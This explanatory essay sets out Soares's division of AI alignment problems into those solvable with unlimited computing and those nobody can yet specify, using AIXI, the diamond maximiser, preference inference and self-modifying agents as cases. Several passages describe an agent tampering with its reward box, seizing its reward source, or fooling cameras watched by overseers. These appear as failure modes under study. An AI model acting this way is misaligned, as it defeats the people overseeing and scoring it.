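# Class 1 and Class 2 problems in AI alignment: solving a problem in principle before solving it in practice

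## The two classes of problem and the case for the second

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. A big enough computer would solve only some of the field's open problems. One example it would solve is a program that must answer questions about pictures, where a sealed box repeatedly shows it a picture and a question, waits for an answer and returns a score. With unlimited computing power, programmers know what to write: a program that searches every possible account of how the box works, keeps the accounts that fit what it has seen, and gives the answers they predict will score well. On a real machine the search would never finish. A harder example is a program that must fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. In 2015 nobody knew how to write that program, however large the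 computer.

Both examples come from *MIRI's Approach*, a post that Nate Soares published in July 2015 on the blog of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares divided the open problems of AI into two types. People know how to solve the first type in principle but not yet in practice. They don't know how to solve the second type even by brute force, with an arbitrarily large computer trying every possibility. Soares wrote that MIRI works on the second type.

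The name "Class 1" comes from a note to the post, and "Class 2" follows from it. In that note, Soares put most of the AI field in Class 1, including deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. He saw deep learning as a powerful tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force but that had been hopeless in practice until a few years before. He thought Class 1 problems were important for making AI more capable but less pressing for alignment. He also warned that the division holds only "imperfectly and heuristically". The picture example, for instance, belongs to Class 1 only if nothing can break the box.

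### What "in principle" means

A problem is solved in principle if we could write down a program today that would solve it given unlimited computing power. Such a program is called an unbounded solution. It is a complete specification, but running it requires an unphysically large or infinite computer. A bounded solution solves the problem, perhaps only approximately, on computers that can exist. Chess had an unbounded solution in 1950, but a program that could beat the world champion came only in 1997.

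The requirement is strict enough to rule out a formula that includes a symbol for "how good this action really is" but doesn't explain how to compute it, because a programmer couldn't implement that part. It does allow approximation, which some readers missed. In a comment on the copy of the post that MIRI put on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell objected that the requirement reflected an old habit in computer science of looking for exact answers, when modern machine learning deals in approximations. Soares replied that he didn't expect exact answers either. He would readily accept a method made mostly of statistical modelling, so long as someone could set it up and know that it would build the kind of world-model he was asking for.

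Hutter drew a version of this distinction before the post, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), where he asked what would remain of AI if computing power were unlimited. He observed that perfect chess would become trivial but driving a car would not, because it is hard even to say exactly what the problem of driving is, let alone to present an algorithm for it. Soares could put such a large share of AI in Class 1 because of the mathematics Hutter then offered.

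### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Hutter built on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Someone sees a string of symbols and wants to know how likely each continuation is. Solomonoff's proposal was to treat every computer program as a hypothesis about where the string came from, and to give short programs more weight than long ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the resulting weight of a string as

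$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,x\,\sqsubseteq\,U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $x$ is the string so far. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and $U(p)$ is what it prints when it runs $p$. The condition $x \sqsubseteq U(p)$ means that this output begins with $x$, so the sum includes only programs that reproduce $x$. The length of $p$ in bits is $|p|$, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance of producing $p$ by flipping a fair coin $|p|$ times, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, one compares the value of $M$ for $x$ followed by 0 with its value for $x$ followed by 1.

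Suppose the string is 010101, and pretend that only three programs reproduce it:

- a program of 10 bits that prints 01 for ever;
- a program of 13 bits that prints 01 three times and then nothing but 1s;
- a program of 15 bits that prints 01 three times, then a single 1, then nothing but 0s.

An 8-bit program that prints only 0s is shorter than any of these, but it is excluded because it got the second symbol wrong. The remaining three have weights of 1/1,024, 1/8,192 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 4 to 1. Only the 10-bit program prints a 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 32/37, or about 86 per cent. If the next symbol is a 1 instead, the 10-bit program is excluded too, and the 13-bit program has four fifths of the remaining weight. The real sum includes infinitely many programs, and their lengths depend on the choice of $U$, but the arithmetic is the same.

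If some computable probability distribution generates the data, Solomonoff induction quickly converges on the right predictions. Leike and Hutter give a bound on its errors. If a predictor that knew the true distribution from the start would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$.

Predicting is not yet acting. AIXI, the agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's weights with a search over plans. It runs in cycles numbered 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is just a number. Its choice in cycle $k$ is

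$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that stands for a possible environment, which takes actions and returns observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of every $q$ that returns exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. As Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), this sum is Solomonoff's $M$ with actions included. The square brackets hold the total reward from the present cycle to the last. The sums over $o$ and $r$ average that total over everything the environment might return, each $\max$ picks the best action at a later step, and $\arg\max$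 gives the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose AIXI has one cycle left and must pull one of two levers. Two environment programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the shorter has eight times the weight of the longer. In the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the longer program, the left gives nothing and the right gives 5. The expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If the right lever gave 10 in the longer program, its expected reward would be 10/9, and AIXI would pull it even though the longer program is less likely to be the true environment.

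*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights. Another agent may still collect more reward in a particular environment. AIXI also needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it values new information to the extent that it expects the information to increase later reward.

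This formula puts many tasks in Class 1 at once, including vision, conversation, chess and driving, provided that something outside the program observes its performance and returns a score. The score serves as the reward, and the formula determines the agent's actions. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) stressed that the agent is completely defined, with no gaps to fill in later.

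Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still go on to print $x$, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will. A computer can only approach $M$ from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that print $x$. AIXI is even harder to compute than $M$. Leike and Hutter proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choice, even if it can revise its answer forever, partly because two actions may have exactly equal value and no general method can detect the tie. They also showed that such an algorithm does exist for an agent that uses a slightly different definition of future reward and accepts any action within a small margin of the best. Soares avoided the problem by referring to Turing machines "up to some complexity limit". Hutter had already defined a similar agent, AIXI*tl*,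 which limits programs to length $l$ and running time $t$. Its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of a thousand bits, about as much as two lines of text, $2^l$ has 302 digits. AIXI*tl* is therefore an unbounded solution in the full sense, because its computing time is finite but far too long for practical use.

The formula also relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent cannot tamper with its reward. AIXI compares plans by the rewards its environment programs predict, without looking inside those programs. If the box that gives out the rewards can be broken, the plan with the highest predicted reward will very likely be to open the box and fix the reward at its maximum, which is why Soares made his box indestructible. The second assumption is that the agent is not part of its environment. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself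 computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, as Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Real machines are part of the world they act on. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed as an open problem what would replace Solomonoff's theory for such machines, that is, which environments count as possible and which of them count as simple. This was clearly a Class 2 problem. Reward-seeking is therefore in Class 1 only if both assumptions hold, and much of alignment concerns cases where they do not.

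### Why the classes are not P and NP

Class 1 and Class 2 are different from P and NP, the classes computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty, though they are easy to confuse. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* defines P as the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It defines NP as those where every yes has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. Sudoku, the example in Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), is slow to fill in but quick to check. Whether P and NP are the same is still an open question in December 2026.

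Any problem in NP has an obvious solution if computing power is unlimited, which is to check every candidate proof. One such problem is a version of the travelling salesman problem, deciding whether a round trip through a set of places exists within a given distance. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Proving that no shorter route exists took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. Anyone could already have written a program of a few lines to compare all the routes, so the difficulty was entirely in the amount of computation required.

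Results about complexity therefore mostly change our estimates of how much computation Class 1 problems require. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* describes as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. That hypothesis concerns how much computation a known kind of search needs. A proof that P equals NP would have much broader consequences, though Axios points out that it might not supply a method fast enough to use. Practical gains can also arrive before a proof. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances already provide most of the good consequences of P = NP while encryption remains secure. None of this would help a programmer who does not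 know what program to write for the diamond machine.

A deeper difference is that membership in P is a mathematical fact, known or not, while membership in Class 2 depends on what people know. A problem leaves Class 2 when someone writes down a program that solves it. A problem also needs an exact statement before anyone can ask whether it is in P, and Class 2 problems often lack one, as Hutter said of driving. A few problems fit neither class. The halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, has an exact statement, but Alan Turing proved that no program solves it, so no new idea about what to compute will help.

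### The argument for working on Class 2

Soares's case for the second class starts with the limits of testing. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search, which breeds and selects candidate designs, to make a circuit that oscillates. One design didn't use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used, but used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers would not have seen this in a simulation that included only the features they thought relevant. Soares expected far more surprises like this from a search process smarter than its designers, and with such a system a surprise after release could be catastrophic. He thought extensive testing was essential but not enough on its own. In response, Cannell proposed testing populations of childlike AIs early and often, and breeding from the safest. That would catch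 many problems, but it assumes that what is safe in a small system stays safe in a large one, which is the point in question.

If tests cannot supply the confidence, it has to come from understanding. Soares and Fallenstein define this as knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. Knowing why a particular system should work has to wait until that system exists, but knowing what problem it should solve does not, and the whole case for starting early depends on that difference.

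The distinction between the classes is useful because, when nobody can solve a problem, it is hard to tell whether they lack computing power or understanding. Assuming unlimited computing power rules out the first explanation, so if people still cannot write the program, they lack some concept it needs. Soares argued that they are probably not ready to design a practical approximation either, because they have nothing yet to approximate.

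One of the LessWrong commenters disputed this, arguing that unlimited computing power may not make a problem harder but can draw attention to the wrong place. With infinite power, an AI could keep a single true model of the world, down to the smallest particle, and theorists then worry about what happens to the goal "make diamond" when that model contains no carbon atoms. A real machine would instead switch between coarse and fine models as the task required. This is a good objection, and it shows that the idealisation that reveals a Class 2 problem can also affect how the problem is stated. But the commenter then restated the problem for a limited machine, as how to make sure that "carbon atom" keeps its meaning from one model to the next, and nobody in the thread had a program for that either. They still disagreed about whether ordinary AI research would come across the answer on its own,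 as the commenter expected.

The last step in Soares's argument is that concepts found in this way will be useful whatever the design of future AI turns out to be. His model was probability theory. Hardly anyone builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but anyone whose system handles uncertainty can use the theory to check, for example, whether the system gives some possibility a prior probability of zero, in which case it can never learn that the possibility is true. In the LessWrong thread he added the example of 1970s expert systems, which were large collections of hand-written rules. He said a whole class of them gave way once Judea Pearl and others had worked out how to represent probabilities in graphs. Cannell instead remembered such graphs taking over quickly in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while in most others the hand-written rules lasted until neural networks replaced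 them.

Later events support Cannell's view of how capable systems get built. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter himself, concede that the theory around AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI. They can interpret the training of large language models as a rough approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, but that interpretation came after the models. This weakens Soares's case only to a limited extent, because he wanted the concepts in order to know when to trust a system, and people can build a system long before they know that.

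He also did not want anyone to run the brute-force programs, and wrote that the point of understanding a problem formally is "not to run the resulting algorithms". Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. An unbounded solution can give researchers something definite to reason about, and AIXI has already been useful in this way. Although nobody has ever run it, researchers could show from its formula alone that a powerful reward maximiser would have reason to seize the source of its rewards.

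## Testing which class a problem is in

You find out which class a problem is in by trying to write a program that solves it. In his post for MIRI, Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter that runs Python and asked how you would program it.

The test has four steps. The first is to define success precisely enough that two people looking at the same outcome would agree on whether it qualifies. The second is to choose the idealisation, which is whatever is granted for the sake of argument. The third is to write the program, and the fourth is to check each line for a term that the machine could not compute even with everything granted. The problem is in Class 1 if there is no such term, and in Class 2 if there is one that nobody knows how to define. Occasionally someone proves that no definition could work, in which case the problem as stated is in neither class.

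In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel described a problem that easily passes this test. Given a mathematical statement, a fixed set of axioms and a number $n$, decide whether the statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A program can list every string of at most $n$ symbols and check whether any is a valid proof. Every step of the program is defined, even though, as Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), for $n = 1000$ the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

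### What to grant

Without Gödel's limit on proof length, the problem changes class. The search still finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. The problem returns to its original class if the programmer may use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will stop. The programmer writes a search that stops only if it finds a proof, then uses the oracle to check whether it will stop.

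*Hypercomputer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines a hypercomputer as any imaginary machine that answers a precise question no finite computer could answer, however large. Oracles come in levels. A level-1 oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but you need a level-2 oracle to know whether a program that consults a level-1 oracle will stop. Without the levels, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself would stop and then do the opposite, which is a contradiction.

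In 2015, Jessica Taylor, who later worked at MIRI, proposed a rule for how much "in principle" should allow. She was commenting as "jessicat" in a LessWrong discussion of Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, which modelled how much safety research the world needs before someone builds a general AI. Taylor wrote that MIRI was often looking for ways to solve the safety problem with a hypercomputer. If researchers found one, they might restate it in terms of things an advanced AI can do, which would turn the safety problem into a problem of building capable AI. Another commenter objected that people who start from a hypercomputer will mostly derive paradoxes. Taylor then narrowed her claim, saying that the unbounded algorithm should, roughly, be a limit of bounded ones, so that a big enough ordinary computer could get as close to the ideal answer as anyone likes.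 Her examples of permitted operations included Solomonoff induction, maximizing an arbitrary function, and finding a proof of a statement if it has one.

Solomonoff's weights satisfy the rule, and so does the version of AIXI that accepts any action close to the best. Exact AIXI fails because no algorithm is sure to settle on its choice. An algorithm can satisfy the rule even if nobody can tell how near it is to its limit. For example, a program for Gödel's problem without the length limit could answer "no proof" until it finds one. For every statement, this program eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody watching can ever treat a "no proof" as final.

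Yudkowsky still gives a reason to consider agents more powerful than ordinary computers. Theorists sometimes want to study two agents, where the first can predict the second directly but the second can only prove things about the first. They can specify this in one line by giving the agents oracles and proof systems of different strengths, and the resulting theorems may be interesting even though nobody will ever build either agent.

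A theorist can grant a machine data as well as computing power. A machine that has never observed a particular person can't work out what that person would say, however long it computes, so someone studying how to interpret behaviour may grant it a complete record of that behaviour. A theorist can also assume, as in AIXI, that nothing can tamper with the reward signal and that the program runs outside the world it acts on. None of these assumptions can replace another, and a verdict of "Class 1" means little unless the reader knows which ones the theorist made.

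### Answering questions for a scoring box

Soares's picture box and a second box he described, whose questions are about a conversation, both pass the test for Class 1. Success means high scores, and the idealisation assumes a huge but finite computer and a box that cannot break. The computer can then compute every term in the brute-force search for the best answers.

If we assume we have the box, we also assume part of the solution, because the box already contains some way of scoring answers. The hard part of stating the problem of vision is saying what makes an answer about a picture correct, and a programmer who has the box never has to say it.

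If the box can break, the highest-scoring plan is probably to pry it open, yet the program still passes the line-by-line check because every term in it is computable. The mistake is in the first step, where the programmer took success to mean "answers the questions well" but then wrote "gets a high score". The two are equivalent, or nearly so, only if the box is indestructible. Anyone using the test therefore has to check that the program is complete and compare what it maximises with their original goal.

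### Making as much diamond as possible

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of writing a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an "unphysically large finite computer". He chose diamond because physics defines it crisply, as carbon atoms that each have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Nobody has to teach the agent anything as complicated as human values. *Ontology identification problem*, another Arbital entry, also assumes that the agent runs outside the physical world and never meets another agent like itself. Given these simplifications, one might expect that someone could write the program.

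Soares broke the task into modelling the world, predicting what each plan would do to it, and ranking the predicted futures. The ranking needs a function that takes a predicted future and returns the amount of diamond in it. But Solomonoff's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and the brute-force method uses only what they print. Two of them might print identical sensor readings, one by simulating atoms and the other by solving equations for fields, and a third might use a method with no part that corresponds to an atom. No part of any of these programs is labelled "carbon". The programmer didn't face this difficulty with the scoring box, because the hypotheses print the score as part of their output.

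Allowing only hypotheses whose basic objects are atoms would get round this problem only until the machine learned better physics. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already described the general case. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. When the agent replaces that model, the goal may lose its definite meaning, and then the agent can't plan until the goal has one again. In Soares's example, the model switches from representing diamond as atoms to representing it as protons, neutrons and electrons. People cope with such changes. They begin with rocks and other people, discover that these consist of atoms, and keep finding deeper levels without being sure that they have reached the lowest. In 2015 nobody could say what data structure would let a program do the same.

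The machine could instead have a reward button, which a supervisor presses whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond. Programmers can mark the reward signal inside a model by hand, which is far easier than marking carbon. Soares accepted this but thought it did not address the original problem. The button turns diamond-making back into the box problem, with a human as the box, and the supervisor may be unable to judge what a much more intelligent machine is doing.

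A similar gap appeared later in machine learning. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to futures that look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well contain information about the tampering, and the open problem is how to extract it.

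There have since been two substantial attempts to address what the diamond machine lacks. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start by rejecting the obvious repair, which is to make every hypothesis include a translation from its own physics into the terms of the goal. The translation would be part of the hypothesis, and it would make absurd claims easy to add. A hypothesis that already contains the word "paperclip" can add, in very few bits, that a constant of physics doubles whenever all paperclips are red.

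Their alternative is to attach value to computations. A diamond maximiser would value simulations of the physics that defines diamond, and would ask whether the universe, whatever it consists of, is running them. The agent holds joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, and an operation called the bridge transform turns these into beliefs about which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output would have required the physical facts to be different. The operation fails with ordinary probabilities, because an agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has to conclude that the universe is always computing it. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can hold a set of probability distributions without assigning a probability to each one. They work through an analogue of the diamond case in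 Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

The framework places an odd restriction on what an agent can want: a universe that runs more computations can never be worse than one that runs fewer. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It has to rank seeing both as the best outcome and seeing neither as the worst. This restriction may suit a diamond maximiser, which has nothing to dislike. It doesn't suit people, as a commenter observed, because they easily imagine things worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know how the framework could represent such outcomes, though she listed some possibilities. A year later, every solution she knew still required accepting something philosophically strange.

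Kosoy and Appel don't give a full program either. They define a measure of how well an agent's source code performs, but they saw no obvious way to define the best possible agent, a "physicalist AIXI". Kosoy also described the choice of starting beliefs as a big open problem. Work on the underlying theory continues, for example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), although robustness is a separate problem from finding the diamonds.

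Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, took up the other half of the difficulty, what happens to a concept when the model changes. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be? They assume that each agent's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

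$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

This condition is called mediation. The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. You can determine it from any one chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

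The proof is short. If either part alone reveals Alice's latent, then her latent is information the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. In the other direction, Bob can choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each accounts for what the two have in common. His latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's under both choices only if hers is a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone.

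The theorem also holds when its conditions are only approximately met. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The second batch nearly always has the same majority side as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Anyone who models the coin by its bias can therefore determine Carol's majority side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

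For the diamond machine, this would mean that some concepts survive a change of physics. If "carbon atom" is a natural latent over two parts of the world, any later theory that agrees about those parts and explains their connection must contain it in some form. But natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open the hard problem of finding which words refer to which latents. They also start with models that are already divided into variables, and Soares's opaque programs have no such division. Neither attempt produces a program that could run on the Jupiter-sized computer, so on this evidence the diamond problem is still in Class 2, though the missing function is now better described.

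### Inferring what a person wants

If programmers can't write a goal down, perhaps a machine can learn it by watching people. In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated the difficult part of this idea by assuming nearly everything else was solved. He supposed that the machine has no limits on its algorithms and has a complete table of what a given person would do after any possible series of observations. Its task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was wide open.

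The table already predicts the person perfectly, so better prediction can't help. A machine that uses it to imitate the person will do exactly as well as the person. To do better, it has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The usual methods assume a simple model of mistakes, for instance that people choose at random but favour better actions. Christiano thought this was good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, but nobody is looking for "reproductive success" as the answer to what a person wants. Christiano thought cognitive science was more likely to show that this question was badly posed than to answer it.

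In terms of the test, the trouble is in the first step, with the word "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how much depends on it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine knows the behaviour $\pi$ and wants to recover $R$. All it has to go on is that

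$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function satisfies this for some planner, because we can choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning. She may like tea and be good at getting what she likes. She may hate tea and always fail to avoid it. Or she may want nothing and be following a script. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because all three explanations predict the same behavior.

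How much damage can this do? Define the regret of a machine's policy $\mu$, for a reward function $R$, as the reward it loses by following $\mu$ when it could have followed the best policy for $R$. A theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved about corrupted reward signals carries over directly:

$$\max_{R}\,\text{Reg}(\mu, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\mu',\,R}\,\text{Reg}(\mu', R)$$

Whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with all its observations gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. So a machine whose only data is a person's behaviour is in the same position as one whose scoring box may have been altered in any way.

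Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't remove this result, although that preference usually removes results of this kind and Solomonoff induction relies on it. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In every explanation of the tea-drinker, applying the planner to the reward function produces her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The script explanation adds only a line or two to that description, so it is among the simplest. So is the explanation that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.

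A second result is worse for anyone hoping to use the machine, because it shows that a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, the new planner and rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Their complexity differs from the original's by no more than the length of the short instruction "reverse the signs". Taking running time into account doesn't help.

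Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could rig a language so that the right answer had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They point to the detail a correct account of bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to account for that difference. Even without this argument, the reversed signs are enough to make simplicity useless as a guide.

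Recovering a person's wants from behaviour and simplicity alone is therefore provably unsolvable as stated, which is the third verdict. As with the halting problem, no cleverer program will help, but here even a halting oracle wouldn't help, because the machine lacks information. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as nearly rational. No amount of observation can supply them. People must already share some, because they constantly judge each other's wants and often agree. If such assumptions are allowed, the problem is open again as a Class 2 problem, since nobody has written down a sufficient set. Christiano's version always allowed for them by using the word "reasonable", so the theorem doesn't show that his version is unsolvable.

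One candidate is to look at how a person decides as well as at what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and her action fits both. Her decision algorithm could show which one she has. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter Bob.

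This works only if the part of the algorithm labelled "chance of winning" stands for that, and the parts of a brain have no labels. So the poker example leads back to the diamond problem, where somebody has to find a concept inside a mechanism that nobody designed for inspection. The example also shows a weakness in Christiano's idealisation, because a complete table of a person's behaviour leaves out how the person arrives at each action, which may be the evidence that matters.

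### Whether a lookup table counts as a solution

Tables also raise a doubt about the whole test for which class a problem is in. Aaronson was arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that no computer could do everything a human mind does. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Aaronson allowed $10^{20}$ bits of conversation, which is generous because people make up their minds about each other quickly. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each, what a certain person would say next. It would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass therefore has to argue about resources.

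If conversation is solvable in principle for that reason, then any task with a time limit seems to be too, and Class 2 would be nearly empty. For example, over any fixed period, the diamond machine receives a finite number of sensor readings and sends a finite number of commands. Of all the tables that match commands to readings, at least one yields the most diamond.

This argument shows only that a suitable program exists, while the test asks for one that someone can write. People do use "in principle" for bare existence, but Soares's question was how *you* would program the computer, and "with the best table" doesn't answer it until you can say how to fill in the table. Someone could fill in the conversation table if they had a scoring box, or if they had unlimited access to the person and could put every possible conversation to them, starting afresh each time. Either way, the problem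 is in Class 1. To fill in the diamond table, the programmer has to work out which command leads to the most diamond, and that requires the same missing function as before.

In 2011 the largest known prime number was $2^{43112609} - 1$. Aaronson points out that "the first prime after that one" also picks out a definite number, and anyone can write a program that is sure to find it, yet mathematicians don't say that they know it. He suggests that they reserve the word "know" for numbers they have a fast method of producing. The test here is more lenient and puts the next prime in Class 1, because we can write a program that would find it. We don't know how to write such a program for the best diamond table. Aaronson also passes on the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take an exponential amount of computing to find, so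 that humans could perhaps never write it.

The objection does show how little follows from a Class 1 verdict. Aaronson complains that the line between finite and infinite is "serenely insensitive" to differences people care about. The test has the same fault, because it doesn't distinguish a program that needs an hour from one that needs a table larger than the universe. The objection is much less troubling for the alignment problems themselves, because even unlimited resources would not be enough to solve them with what we know now. In Christiano's problem, the programmer starts with a lookup table whose rows are all filled in correctly, and nobody yet knows how to get from that table to what the person wants.

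## Reducing a problem to the part nobody can solve

Christiano's lookup table shows how much a theorist can assume and still be left with the hard part of a problem. Soares used the same method to find problems, asking in MIRI's 2015 post what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if we had lots of computing power and very simple goals. A note to the post mentions another approach, asking whether we could build an aligned AI if we could already predict human behaviour reliably.

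The question produces a long list, so Soares kept only the problems that passed three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could do productive mathematics on it right away. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out anything that ordinary research on more capable AI would probably solve. And it had to be critical, meaning that we couldn't safely hand it to a machine before solving it ourselves. Soares expected machines to take over many technical problems eventually. We could ask a machine for a faster way of sorting lists, for example, and check the answer by running it. But if we ask a machine how machines should reason, the quality of its answer depends on the same reasoning we were worried about.

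Soares expected people to dispute his claim that the question leads to problems whose solutions will help with any design of AI, and thought few would object to the filters. But the filters also rest on debatable judgements, especially the second, because deciding whether a problem is uncrowded requires forecasting what other researchers will do.

### From a vague worry to a precise problem

Yudkowsky described a method for this kind of work and called it unbounded analysis. You simplify the problem and try to write an unbounded solution. If your solution seems to miss the point, you say exactly what is wrong with it. You turn that complaint into a desideratum, a property that every later solution must have, and try again. The method has succeeded when you have a few precise desiderata and no program that meets them all.

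His main example was an agent that can rewrite its own code or build a replacement. The problem is how it could approve a successor that has the same goals and will in turn approve a successor of its own. Researchers call this tiling, because the pattern repeats with each generation like tiles on a floor. They worked on it for about nine years, entirely on paper.

Suppose the agent has unlimited computing power and knows the rules of its world. It can fully simulate a proposed successor, see everything the successor would do and what would result, and build it if the results are good. This is a complete unbounded solution, but it is useless as a theory of agents that improve themselves. The agent has to be larger than any successor it simulates exactly, so every generation has to be smaller than the one before.

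The first requirement, which follows from the complaint, is that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) pointed out that people already do this. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could justifiably believe it was trying to win. Alignment researchers call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, gives the reason: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

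This requirement excludes the usual idealised model of a rational agent as well as simulation. Such an agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the action with the best average result according to its beliefs, and it knows every logical consequence of those beliefs. It would therefore already know what its successor was going to do, so the model can't represent the situation we want to study.

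### The Löbian obstacle

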